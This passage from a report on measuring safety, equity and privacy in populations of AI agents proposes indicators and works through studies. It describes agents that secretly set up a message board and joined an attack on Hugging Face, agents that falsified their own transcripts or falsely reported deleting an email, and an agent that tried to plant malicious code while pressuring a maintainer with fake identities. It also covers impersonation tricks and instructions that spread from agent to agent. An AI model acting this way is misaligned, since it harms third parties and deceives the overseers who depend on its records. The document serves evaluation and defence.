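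The order of the disturbances creates another difficulty. All the towns began in the same state, but by day 13 each had its own history of fraud, rumours and deaths, so its response to the diaries reflects that history as well as its model. To separate the two, an evaluator could present the disturbances in different orders and leave some towns undisturbed.

### Observing a real population

In a simulation, an evaluator can restart the population, change one condition and keep every log. An evaluator observing a real system can do none of this, but the consequences are real and the realism of the setting is not in doubt. Mixing the two kinds of evidence would distort any count of real events. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry for the first Emergence World, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), although the arson happened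 only in the simulation.

The best-documented real case is from July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation of their hacking skills. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate, and many of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI, which let them examine the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the results.

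The investigators worked mainly from the contents of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators could also follow activity hour by hour and sort messages by purpose. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack.

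The logs also contained evidence of the population's structure. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with it, directly or through others. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but an evaluator can still trace influence through a large population this way without reading every log.

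These counts need a denominator. Of the agents that used the board, 58% joined the attack, compared with at most a few percent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. The first figure better shows what happens once agents can communicate, and the second how often a launched agent ends up in an attack. Reporting only one figure could make the same event look either typical or rare.

METR also checked how complete its data were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It estimates that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any evaluator with two independent records of the same population can use this method, for instance by looking up a sample of clinic bookings in the agents' logs.

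Some gaps were harder to close. Agents also communicated through other channels, although probably much less. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that METR found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had altered other records without leaving traces. An evaluator can usually trust the log in a simulation such as CIVA, but needs to check it when agents have a reason to mislead the evaluator and some access to the records.

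The investigators couldn't read everything because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These analysis agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR found no sign that the analysis agents lied but isn't confident it would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

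That account still matters for judging values. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, and that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They also cooperated remarkably well. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. CIVA's social capital formula, which compares cooperation with betrayal inside the community, would probably have given them an excellent score during the attack.

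METR didn't investigate whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how far the agents had compromised the systems they attacked. Its figures therefore measure the agents' activity but not how much harm they did. To include harm in a system score, an evaluator would need records from Hugging Face and from anyone whose data the agents reached.

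## Indicators for public safety

An evaluator needs a definition of harm before counting it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a report for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which AI systems directly or indirectly lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If such harm was only plausible, the report calls the event a hazard. The city in the clinic example could use this definition without the part about rights, since equity and privacy need their own indicators.

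The table lists a small set of proposed indicators. Researchers have used most of them separately, but apparently nobody has combined them for a population of agents.

| Level | Indicator | Definition | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Harmful-action rate | Tasks in which the agent takes at least one prohibited action, divided by all tasks it attempted in a month | A list of prohibited actions, records that the agent can't edit, and a count of all tasks |
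| Group | Reproduction number | Average number of further agents that each affected agent leads to take the harmful action in one population run | Time-stamped messages and shared files, from runs with and without a planted instruction or error |
| System | Severity-weighted incidents | Incidents multiplied by their severity weights, per 10,000 tasks in a month | Incident reports with severity classes, and a count of all tasks |
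| | Near misses | Hazards that caused no harm, per 10,000 tasks in a month | The same, plus a note of what prevented the harm |
| | Time to detection | Median hours from the first harmful action to the operator's first alert, for events that began in a month | The time of both, including for events that came to light much later |

### Harmful actions per task

The evaluator has to list the prohibited actions before the test. A booking agent, for example, must not cancel a stranger's appointment to free a slot for its own resident. The evaluator also has to decide whether failed attempts count. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) counts only prohibited changes that an agent makes, and ignores harmful text and unsuccessful attempts. This is too lenient for public safety. An agent that submits malicious code to a software project has done something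 dangerous even if a reviewer rejects it. It is better to count the submission and record separately whether any harm followed.

An agent's own account of its actions is a poor data source. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and largely unrestricted control of their own virtual machines, then let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent reported that it had deleted a secret email, but its owner found the message still in the mailbox. In the clinic example, the evaluator should therefore look for wrongful cancellations in the clinics' booking register.

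The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives figures for a harmful-action rate in its *Incident Report* (2026). The report covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

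The 19 actions average 0.16 per run, but a single agent took most of them in one sustained effort. The share of runs with at least one such action is more informative, at 10 of 122, or 8.2% (95% confidence interval about 4.5% to 14.4%). The interval assumes that the runs were independent, but some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, so the real uncertainty is greater.

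The average also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. If AISI had tested Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the overall rate would probably have been higher.

These figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in deployment, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access. Some of the prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. The conditions made the attacks possible, but agents took no such actions in 112 runs, and some agents misbehaved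 even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. A city would have to test its own booking agents with their normal safeguards on to estimate how often they misbehave.

### When a test finds nothing

Many safety tests will find no harmful actions at all. If each of n independent tasks has a probability p of a harmful action, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

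(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials with no harmful actions, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 1%, which at 10,000 tasks a day would mean about 100 harmful actions a day. To rule out more than one a day, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials with no harmful actions. A single harmful action in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

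Small tests cannot rule out substantial rates of harmful actions. Wu and colleagues found harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks. They used 20 scenarios, so 5% corresponds to one scenario, and even finding no harmful actions is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. They acknowledge that their sample is too small to measure very low rates. Similarly, the five models that took no unsanctioned actions in AISI's test had fewer than nine runs each on average. Even nine runs without an unsanctioned action are compatible with a rate of up to 28%.

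The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful when people are trying to make an agent fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed. Then one of them changed their display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel, where the agent accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files on request. An attacker who knows such a trick can use it every time, so the number of earlier failed attempts is weak evidence of the risk.

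### Faults that agents share

Two populations with the same average failure rate can pose very different dangers. Suppose each of the 100 booking agents fails on 0.1% of days, where a failure means that it wrongly cancels an appointment. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 per day in any case. If the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is

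1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%.

If all the failures come from one fault in the shared harness, the chance is only 0.1%, but all 100 agents fail at once.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure on a given day | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than five failures on a given day | About 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
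| Chance of a full year without failures | Practically zero | 69% |

Clinic staff who can correct five wrongful cancellations a day by hand can cope with independent failures almost indefinitely. If the agents share a fault, staff will probably see no wrongful cancellations for a year or more and then face 100 in a day. An evaluator who reported only the share of days with a failure would rate the shared fault as safer.

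Real populations probably fall between these two cases. Suppose a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared fault and the rest are independent. At least one agent then fails on 8.6% of days, which is hard to distinguish from the 9.5% expected if all failures were independent, but all 100 agents fail together on one day in 10,000. The evaluator should report the largest number of agents that failed on the same day, and list what the agents have in common, such as the model version, harness, instructions and data sources. If the record is clean but short, this list may be the only warning of a shared fault. Buying models from several companies removes one common cause, although Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the models may still have similar priorities.

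Agents can also share a bad method of checking. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. But both checked his claim through the owner's account on the chat platform Discord, which was one of the accounts the impostor had supposedly taken over. One agent commented that the other had "caught it too—good redundancy". If the story had been true, both would have been wrong for the same reason, so the second agent added almost no protection.

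### Spread from agent to agent

Agents can also fail together because one leads the others astray. Wu and colleagues compare this to an epidemic in which one agent starts a harmful course of action, others adopt it and pass it on, and some recover by recognising that something is wrong.

To test how readily agents join in, researchers gave each agent the record of a harmful course of action already under way and told it to continue. In four setups, agents carried out the prohibited action in 40–95% of scenarios. The rates were 5 to 45 percentage points lower when the researchers requested the same harmful goal directly. An agent that almost never starts anything harmful may therefore still join in, and the individual indicator won't detect this.

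The reproduction number R, a standard measure in epidemiology, combines this susceptibility with the amount of contact:

R = c × p,

where c is the number of other agents that an affected agent exposes, and p is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the harmful action and passes it on. Suppose each booking agent's messages reach eight others. If p is 10%, R is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out after affecting about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average. If p is 20%, R is 1.6, and the outbreak can keep growing until few unaffected agents remain or someone intervenes.

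The percentages reported by Wu and colleagues can't simply replace p in the formula. With an adoption rate of 40%, R would exceed 1 if each affected agent exposed at least three others. But the study did not observe a chain of agents infecting one another, and an agent that adopts a harmful action might not pass it on. Wu and colleagues also inserted the harmful record directly into the agent's history, and an ordinary message from another agent may carry less authority.

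The number of contacts can be just as hard to determine, because agents may be able to communicate when their operator believes they are isolated. Wu and colleagues checked mini-SWE-agent, a popular testing tool that runs each agent in a separate software container. By default the containers shared a network, and a file in one could be read from the other. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so this shows only that a path existed, but it is still a good reason to test the connections before assuming that c is zero. Even agents with no direct channel can affect one another through files that their users exchange. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports simulations of such exchanges in which malicious instructions reached 60–80% of agents, in chains of up to eight steps.

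The average also doesn't show whether many agents spread the behavior or only a few. If 100 affected agents recruit 80 others, R is 0.8 whether 80 of the 100 recruit one agent each or a single coordinator recruits all 80. In the second case, removing the coordinator would probably stop the outbreak. Evaluators should therefore publish the distribution of recruits per agent along with the average.

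The probability of adoption may change as an instruction passes from agent to agent, since agents shorten and rephrase what they pass on. *Mind Viruses* (2026) measures this probability at each step by letting a newly affected agent talk to many unaffected ones in parallel conversations. Suppose half the agents adopt an instruction directly from its source, but only 20% adopt it from the next agent and 5% from the one after that. A test of the first step alone would greatly overestimate the danger.

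Errors can spread without anyone intending harm. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) scores the errors in each agent's output and calculates the ratio between the scores of consecutive agents in a chain. A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so the scores themselves also matter. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) follows a single false claim through a network of agents. In one version of its model, each source gives an agent an independent chance of adopting the claim. If that chance is 20%, an agent that hears the claim from three others adopts it with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. This version may underestimate the risk for conformist agents, which De Marzo and colleagues found to react sharply once a majority forms.

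When two booking agents in a working system both cancel strangers' appointments, one may have copied the other, or both may have received the same faulty update. The order of events and the message log can help distinguish these causes, but an experiment is more reliable. The evaluator plants a harmful instruction in one agent in half of the population runs, plants nothing in the other half, and compares how many of the remaining agents take the harmful action in each set of runs.

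*Agents of Chaos* contains examples of spread in a live setting. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep it in a document that he could edit. He later added a "holiday" on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, and Ash tried to. Ash also sent the document to another agent without being asked. This exposed the second agent to the rules, but Shapira and colleagues don't report that it followed them, so this case would add to c but not necessarily to R. In a later test, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it to spread a false accusation against a named person, and Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list.

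Agents also resisted manipulation in some cases. One refused to post a disguised instruction that would have told other agents to spread false information. Another noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to it and a second agent, and warned that agent, which then became more cautious. These cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt and explicitly did not aim to estimate how often agents fail. The warning does show why a city shouldn't try to minimise all influence between agents, since cutting every connection would block warnings as well as harmful instructions.

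### Severity, near misses and detection

A booking error that costs someone an hour should count for less than one that leads to a death. Perset and colleagues sort events into hazards, serious hazards, incidents, serious incidents and disasters. To turn the classes into one number, an evaluator can calculate

S = 10,000 × Σ w_s n_s / T,

where n_s is the number of events in class s, w_s is the weight of that class, and T is the number of tasks. The near-miss indicator already covers hazards, so S includes only the three classes in which harm occurred.

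The OECD framework provides classes of events but no weights for them, and the choice of weights can change which system looks safer. Suppose one booking system causes 12 ordinary incidents in a month, while another with the same number of tasks causes 2 ordinary incidents and 1 serious one. If a serious incident counts as 5 ordinary ones, the totals are 12 and 7, and the second system looks safer. If it counts as 20, the totals are 12 and 22, and the first looks safer. The city should set the weights in advance and publish the number of events in each class so that others can apply different weights.

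A score based only on actual harm would have missed what happened at AISI, whose investigation found no real-world harm. The malicious code failed because a human maintainer rejected it, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. A count of near misses would include these cases, especially if it recorded whether a technical barrier or an attentive stranger prevented the harm.

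Near misses are awkward to use as a target, however, because a rising count may mean either that the agents are getting worse or that operators are monitoring them more closely. If the city punished operators for every near miss, they would have a good reason to stop looking. A wiser policy would require operators to report near misses and penalize only actual harm and concealment.

Time to detection measures how quickly monitoring finds unsanctioned activity. At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and the first internal alert came on the morning of 28 July, two to three and a half days later. According to the technical report that Willison summarises, the main attack lasted 34.5 hours, and an outside user publicly warned that the code contained malware. The evaluator has to specify whose discovery counts as detection, because a public warning doesn't stop an agent if its operator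 never reads it.

After the alert, AISI stopped all runs within an hour. That is quick for people but may be too slow for a population of agents. If each affected agent affects two others (R = 2) and each step takes ten minutes, the number of affected agents could grow from one to more than 60 in 50 minutes, although growth would slow as fewer unaffected agents remained. The acceptable response time therefore depends on how fast harm can spread.

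Undetected events also distort the average detection time, since they aren't counted in it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI agents used an obscure German programming wiki as a message board for about six weeks, and outside researchers uncovered this months later. Until then, no average could have included the episode. An operator that notices only the most obvious incidents may therefore have a very short average detection time. To correct for this, the city could stage harmless test incidents without telling the monitoring staff, and record what share of them the staff find and how quickly.

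### Incident databases and missing denominators

Public databases collect incidents from many operators, which no single city could do. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, contains human-reviewed reports of harms and near harms. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds events in news reports, so it depends on what journalists cover. A wrongful cancellation that harms one patient will probably never appear there, while a spectacular failure may generate dozens of articles.

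Calculating a failure rate from either source requires data on how often people used the systems. If the number of reported incidents doubles in a year while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, assuming that the same share of incidents gets reported. The framework of Perset and colleagues has 29 fields, including one for how widely a system is deployed, but the options for that field are broad categories such as "narrow deployment (e.g. company/city)". This category would cover both a city with 100 booking agents and one with 100,000.

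Only seven of the fields in Perset and colleagues' framework for reporting AI incidents are mandatory. They include severity and the type of harm, but not the date, the name of the AI system or the number of people affected. An optional field for incidents linked to the interaction of several AI systems is useful for agent populations, but it doesn't distinguish agents that influenced one another from agents that shared a fault. The framework has no field for the date of detection. Perset and colleagues intend it as a common minimum and expect some authorities to make more fields mandatory. A city that licenses booking agents could require operators to report every incident, including when it began and when they noticed it, and to submit their total number of tasks each month, even if there were no incidents.

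## Indicators for equity

Equity indicators show how harms and benefits are distributed, usually between social groups, meaning people who share a characteristic such as sex or place of residence. Suppose a city's booking agents wrongly cancel very few appointments, all for residents of the southern district. Safety indicators would record the low total but not its concentration in one district.

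Unequal treatment can arise at each of the three levels. A single agent may treat two similar people differently. Several agents may produce unequal treatment by interacting, even if none of them intends it. The system's rules may favour some people, as the clinics' booking rule does, even when every agent behaves faultlessly. The table lists a proposed indicator for each level.

| Level | Indicator | Definition |
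|---|---|---|
| Individual | Paired-case difference | Share of file pairs that differ only in social group and get different decisions, minus the same share for pairs of identical files |
| Group | Interaction gap | Difference between social groups in the decisions of interacting agents, minus the difference when the same agents decide alone |
| System | Outcome gap | Difference in average outcome between named social groups over a fixed period, reported with the outcome of the worst-off group |

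### Like cases

The fairness test in the clinic example is a paired-case test that changes a resident's name, sex or ethnic origin. The agents in that example never changed their behaviour, but real agents may decide differently even when given the same file twice. If decisions differ for 9% of the pairs with changed names and 5% of the identical pairs, only about 4 percentage points are due to the name. The evaluator should also report which social group each difference favours, because 90 differing pairs out of 1,000 could split 45 to 45 or 80 to 10.

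An agent can pass this test and still discriminate, for instance by inferring ethnic origin from an address that stays the same in both files. Real residents of two districts also differ in more than their names. The evaluator therefore has to compare actual decisions as well.

### Parity and error rates

Demographic parity requires the same share of each social group to get the favourable decision. Under the original booking rule, 30% of northern residents and no southern residents get an appointment on days 1 to 3, so the gap is 30 percentage points.

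Parity does not account for differences in need. Suppose half of northern callers to an emergency line have urgent cases, but only a fifth of southern callers do. If 35% of callers from each district get an early appointment, at least 30% of the northern callers with urgent cases get none, while at least 15% of all southern callers get one for a non-urgent case.

Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, take need into account. This criterion requires the miss rate (the share of urgent callers whom the agent turns down) and the false-positive rate (the share of non-urgent callers whom it approves) to be the same in each district. One could also require equal precision, where precision is the share of approved callers who are urgent. The next table shows an invented agent that decides on 1,000 calls from each district.

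| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent callers | 500 | 200 |
| Urgent callers approved | 400 | 160 |
| Non-urgent callers approved | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

The agent is equally precise in both districts and misses the same share of urgent callers, yet a non-urgent caller is four times as likely to get an early appointment in the north. This follows from arithmetic. Let p be the base rate (the share of callers who are urgent), m the miss rate and v the precision. Out of N callers, the agent correctly approves (1 − m)pN. For each correct approval it makes (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong approvals by the (1 − p)N non-urgent callers gives

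false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If v and m are the same in both districts but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the agent makes no wrong approvals or approves no urgent callers. The agent could raise the southern false-positive rate to 20% by approving 160 non-urgent callers instead of 40, but its precision there would drop to 50%.

Chouldechova published this formula in 2017 in a study of tools that predict reoffending. The formula explains how both sides in the dispute over the court tool COMPAS could be right. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg et al., 2016) proves a similar result for numerical risk scores. Scores are calibrated if a given score implies the same probability in every group. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, calibrated scores cannot also have equal averages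 across groups both among people who are truly positive and among those who are truly negative.

The city can still measure fairness despite this result, but it has to decide which mistake matters most. For urgent appointments, that is probably missing an urgent case, since an untreated emergency is worse than an unnecessary early visit. The city could require equal miss rates and publish the other measures alongside them. It should also check the base rates. If nurses in the south overlook more urgent cases, the recorded base rate there will be too low, and all the calculations that use it will be wrong.

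### Inequality as a single number

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a quantity is spread. For n amounts sorted from the smallest, x_1, to the largest, x_n, it is

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) x_i / (n Σ x_i).

It is 0 when all amounts are equal and approaches 1 when one of many recipients gets everything. If four social groups of equal size receive 10, 20, 30 and 40 early appointments,

G = (−3×10 − 1×20 + 1×30 + 3×40) / (4×100) = 0.25.

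If the group with 10 appointments and the group with 40 swap places, the Gini coefficient stays the same because the sorted amounts don't change. In the clinic example, 500 residents wait one day, 500 wait two days, and so on up to 20 days under both booking rules. The coefficient is therefore 0.32 under both, even though putting the requests in random order nearly closes the gap between the districts. The city therefore has to report the gap between named groups alongside the coefficient.

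The Atkinson index, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, lets the evaluator choose how much weight to give to those with the least:

A = 1 − (1/μ) × [(1/n) Σ x_i^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)).

Here μ is the average amount, and a larger ε gives more weight to small amounts. For ε = 1, the geometric mean replaces the term after the multiplication sign. For the four groups above, A is 0.06 with ε = 0.5, 0.11 with ε = 1 and 0.23 with ε = 2. The last value means that someone this concerned about the worst-off would accept 23% fewer appointments in total if every group got the same number. The index at least makes this value judgment explicit, whereas the Gini coefficient's weights are implicit in its formula. Like the Gini coefficient, the index stays the same when two groups swap places.

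A simpler option is to report the outcome of the worst-off group. In the clinic example, the average wait in the worse-off district falls from 15.5 days to about 10.5 under the random rule. This measure can't improve merely because others lose. If all four groups got nine early appointments, the Gini and Atkinson indices would both fall to zero, but the worst-off group would have one fewer than before. Because the worst-off measure ignores every other group, it works best together with the gap.

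### Bias that grows through interaction

Groups of agents can develop preferences that their members didn't show alone, as the naming games demonstrated. Several recent experiments tested whether these group preferences also affect decisions about people.

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, built 20 systems of three different models each. The models debated for up to five rounds whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or was a high credit risk. The researchers compared each system's gap in accuracy between men and women with the gap for each of its models alone. In one system, the models had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points alone and 13.3 or 13.6 together, depending on the form of the debate. In another, gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points shrank to 9.2 or 7.7.

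Debate usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly, with a median change of −3% for income and −8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. On other measures, such as precision, a few gaps grew about tenfold. These increases may be less dramatic than they sound, because a rise from 0.3 points to 3 is also tenfold. The income test used only 488 people, so a two-point change reflects different decisions about a handful of them. The measures also use absolute differences, so a gap can stay the same while the advantage passes from men to women. Still, the single models' gaps didn't predict the system's, and Madigan and colleagues are right to recommend testing the whole system.

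Deliberately planting a bias makes it easier to trace. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, secretly instructed some agents to favour female or male students when predicting who would fail a course. They measured the effect as

F = (b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o),

where b is the predicted failure rate without the instruction and r the rate with it, f stands for the favoured group and o for the other. If the instruction lowers the favoured group's rate from 30% to 20% and raises the other's from 30% to 35%, F is 0.15. Because it compares each system with its own unbiased version, F leaves out any gap that existed before.

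Wu, Jiang and colleagues tested a system of three agents, which explained the data, made a prediction and judged disputed cases. With Gemini 3, biasing the agents one at a time in favour of female students in a mathematics course had effects of 0.103, 0.077 and 0.008, or 0.188 in total. Biasing all three at once had an effect of 0.366. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, the joint effect was smaller than the sum, for instance 0.090 against 0.184 for Claude. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of its parts and that other models show similar patterns. An evaluator can't estimate a system's bias by adding up the biases of its agents, because the sum may be too low or too high.

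The same system also included a conventional statistical model and kept that model's prediction whenever the predicting agent agreed with it. This design reduced the effect of a biased predicting agent by 74% on average, compared with a system without the statistical model or the judge. The protection weakened when all the agents were biased, because more cases then went to a biased judge.

The way agents communicate also affects how often they stereotype. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), four agents took on the identities of social groups and answered questions from the bias benchmark BBQ. With GPT-4.1 mini, a single agent avoided stereotypes in 86.4% of cases. All four agents avoided them in 84.3% of conversations when they cooperated, but in only 26.7% when they competed.

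Four agents have four chances to give a stereotyped answer, so the small drop under cooperation isn't evidence of amplification. If each agent independently avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time, all four would do so in only 56% of conversations. Cooperation may therefore have helped, whereas competition clearly did harm. An evaluator should compare a group against the same number of agents working separately. Nguyen and colleagues also found fewer stereotypes when each agent saw fewer of the others' answers, and operators can control how many each agent sees.

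*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) asked agents to divide probabilities among three people who differed in age, sex and race, such as visa applicants, and measured bias by the Gini coefficient of these probabilities. If one agent answers 60%, 20% and 20% and the next answers 70%, 20% and 10%, the coefficient rises from 0.27 to 0.40. After the agents had passed their answers through four successive networks, the coefficient was 2.04 times its initial value for GPT-4o mini and 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1.

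These numbers show that agents became more decisive, not necessarily more biased. One candidate may have the better claim, and the coefficient would be the same whichever candidate the agents preferred. At least one of the prompts also told agents to consider age, race and gender, so they were partly following instructions. A separate count of the final choices in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents is more relevant to equity, and it shows that the choices favoured younger people, women and Black people. In another test, Li and colleagues added a sentence saying that young people often accomplish innovative achievements, and the agents increasingly favoured the youngest visa applicant. They call the sentence neutral, but it plainly invites a preference by age.

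### People with weaker agents

People can also get unequal results because some have better agents than others. The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. The agents negotiated without human intervention. Anthropic ran four parallel markets. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

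The random assignment matters because people who ordinarily choose better agents may also own better goods or write better instructions. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices.

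People hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the ends of the scale stand for buyer and seller, these averages are a poor test, because Haiku's losses in the two roles would cancel out. The rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This split could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference. A city still shouldn't rely on complaints to find out whether some residents have worse agents, because residents rarely see what another agent would have got them.

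In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar disadvantage in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as weak ones. Compared with sales between two strong agents, weak buyers paid about 2% more and weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, or 14% less in the worst case. These percentages refer to the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit. The loss of profit would be much larger. For example, a seller who pays 80 for a product and sells it for 86 instead of 100 receives 14% less money but makes 70% less profit.

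Weak agents also exposed poorer users to the risk of overspending. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases overall, and no model did so when the budget covered the retail price. But agents with large budgets bargained less, and their users got smaller discounts. An evaluator should therefore report overspending and prices separately for each income group.

A more capable model doesn't always get its user a better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers represented by GPT-4o mini could expect a profit of $2,782, compared with $2,059 for the much newer GPT-5.2, even after accounting for GPT-4o mini's failed and irrational deals. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between model size and bargaining performance. General benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to which users will get worse deals. Giving everyone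 the same model may not ensure equity either, since Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found effects of users' demographic characteristics and prompting strategies.

The best indicator is how much results differ when the same people get different agents. In the clinic example, the evaluator could simulate the booking again with the two districts' agents swapped. The north would then have the longer waits, which would show that the agents' connections caused the gap, not differences between the residents.

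### Which social groups to compare

Madigan and colleagues compared men with women, as did Wu, Jiang and colleagues, but a system can treat both sexes equally and still fail another group. Checking several characteristics one at a time can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose older residents wait 8 days in the north and 13 in the south, younger residents wait 13 days in the north and 8 in the south, and all four groups are the same size. Both districts and both age groups then average 10.5 days, although older residents in the south wait five days longer than those in the north.

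Comparing every possible combination produces false alarms, because small groups differ by chance. Even if the clinics handled requests in random order, the average waits of two groups of 50 residents would differ by more than two days about 8% of the time. An evaluator who makes 100 such comparisons should expect about eight false alarms. The city should choose its main comparisons before seeing the results, preferably with advice from residents who know where problems have occurred. It can still look for other gaps, but should confirm any it finds in a new population run.

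### The need for sensitive data

To calculate a gap, the evaluator has to know which social group each person belongs to. If the city deletes ethnic origin from the residents' files, agents can still infer it from other details, but the city can no longer measure the gap. Collecting it reduces residents' privacy, so the booking agents shouldn't receive it. An independent auditor could hold the data separately, match it to the clinics' register and publish only averages for groups large enough that nobody can identify a resident.

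If the city doesn't want to hold such data for everyone, it could ask a random sample of residents to volunteer it, although those who refuse may have had the worst experiences. Guessing people's social groups from their names or addresses avoids asking anyone but usually makes gaps look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups wait an average of 5.5 and 15.5 days, and the auditor puts a random 10% of each into the wrong group. The measured averages would be 6.5 and 14.5 days, so the gap would look like 8 days instead of 10. With 40% in the wrong group, the gap would look like 2 days and meet the city's limit.

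## Indicators for privacy

A privacy indicator needs to account for who receives sensitive information and what they use it for. A resident loses no privacy by telling a nurse about her addiction, but a message telling her employer the same thing would be a serious breach. An indicator that only counted how often sensitive facts appear in messages would score both cases the same. It would also penalise an auditor who holds residents' ethnic origin solely to calculate an equity gap.

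### Contextual integrity

Many privacy tests for agents build on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. It treats privacy as a property of information flows, not of the information itself. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people originally shared the information. To judge a flow, an evaluator has to know the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information describes), the type of information and the condition of transfer, such as consent or a promise of confidentiality.

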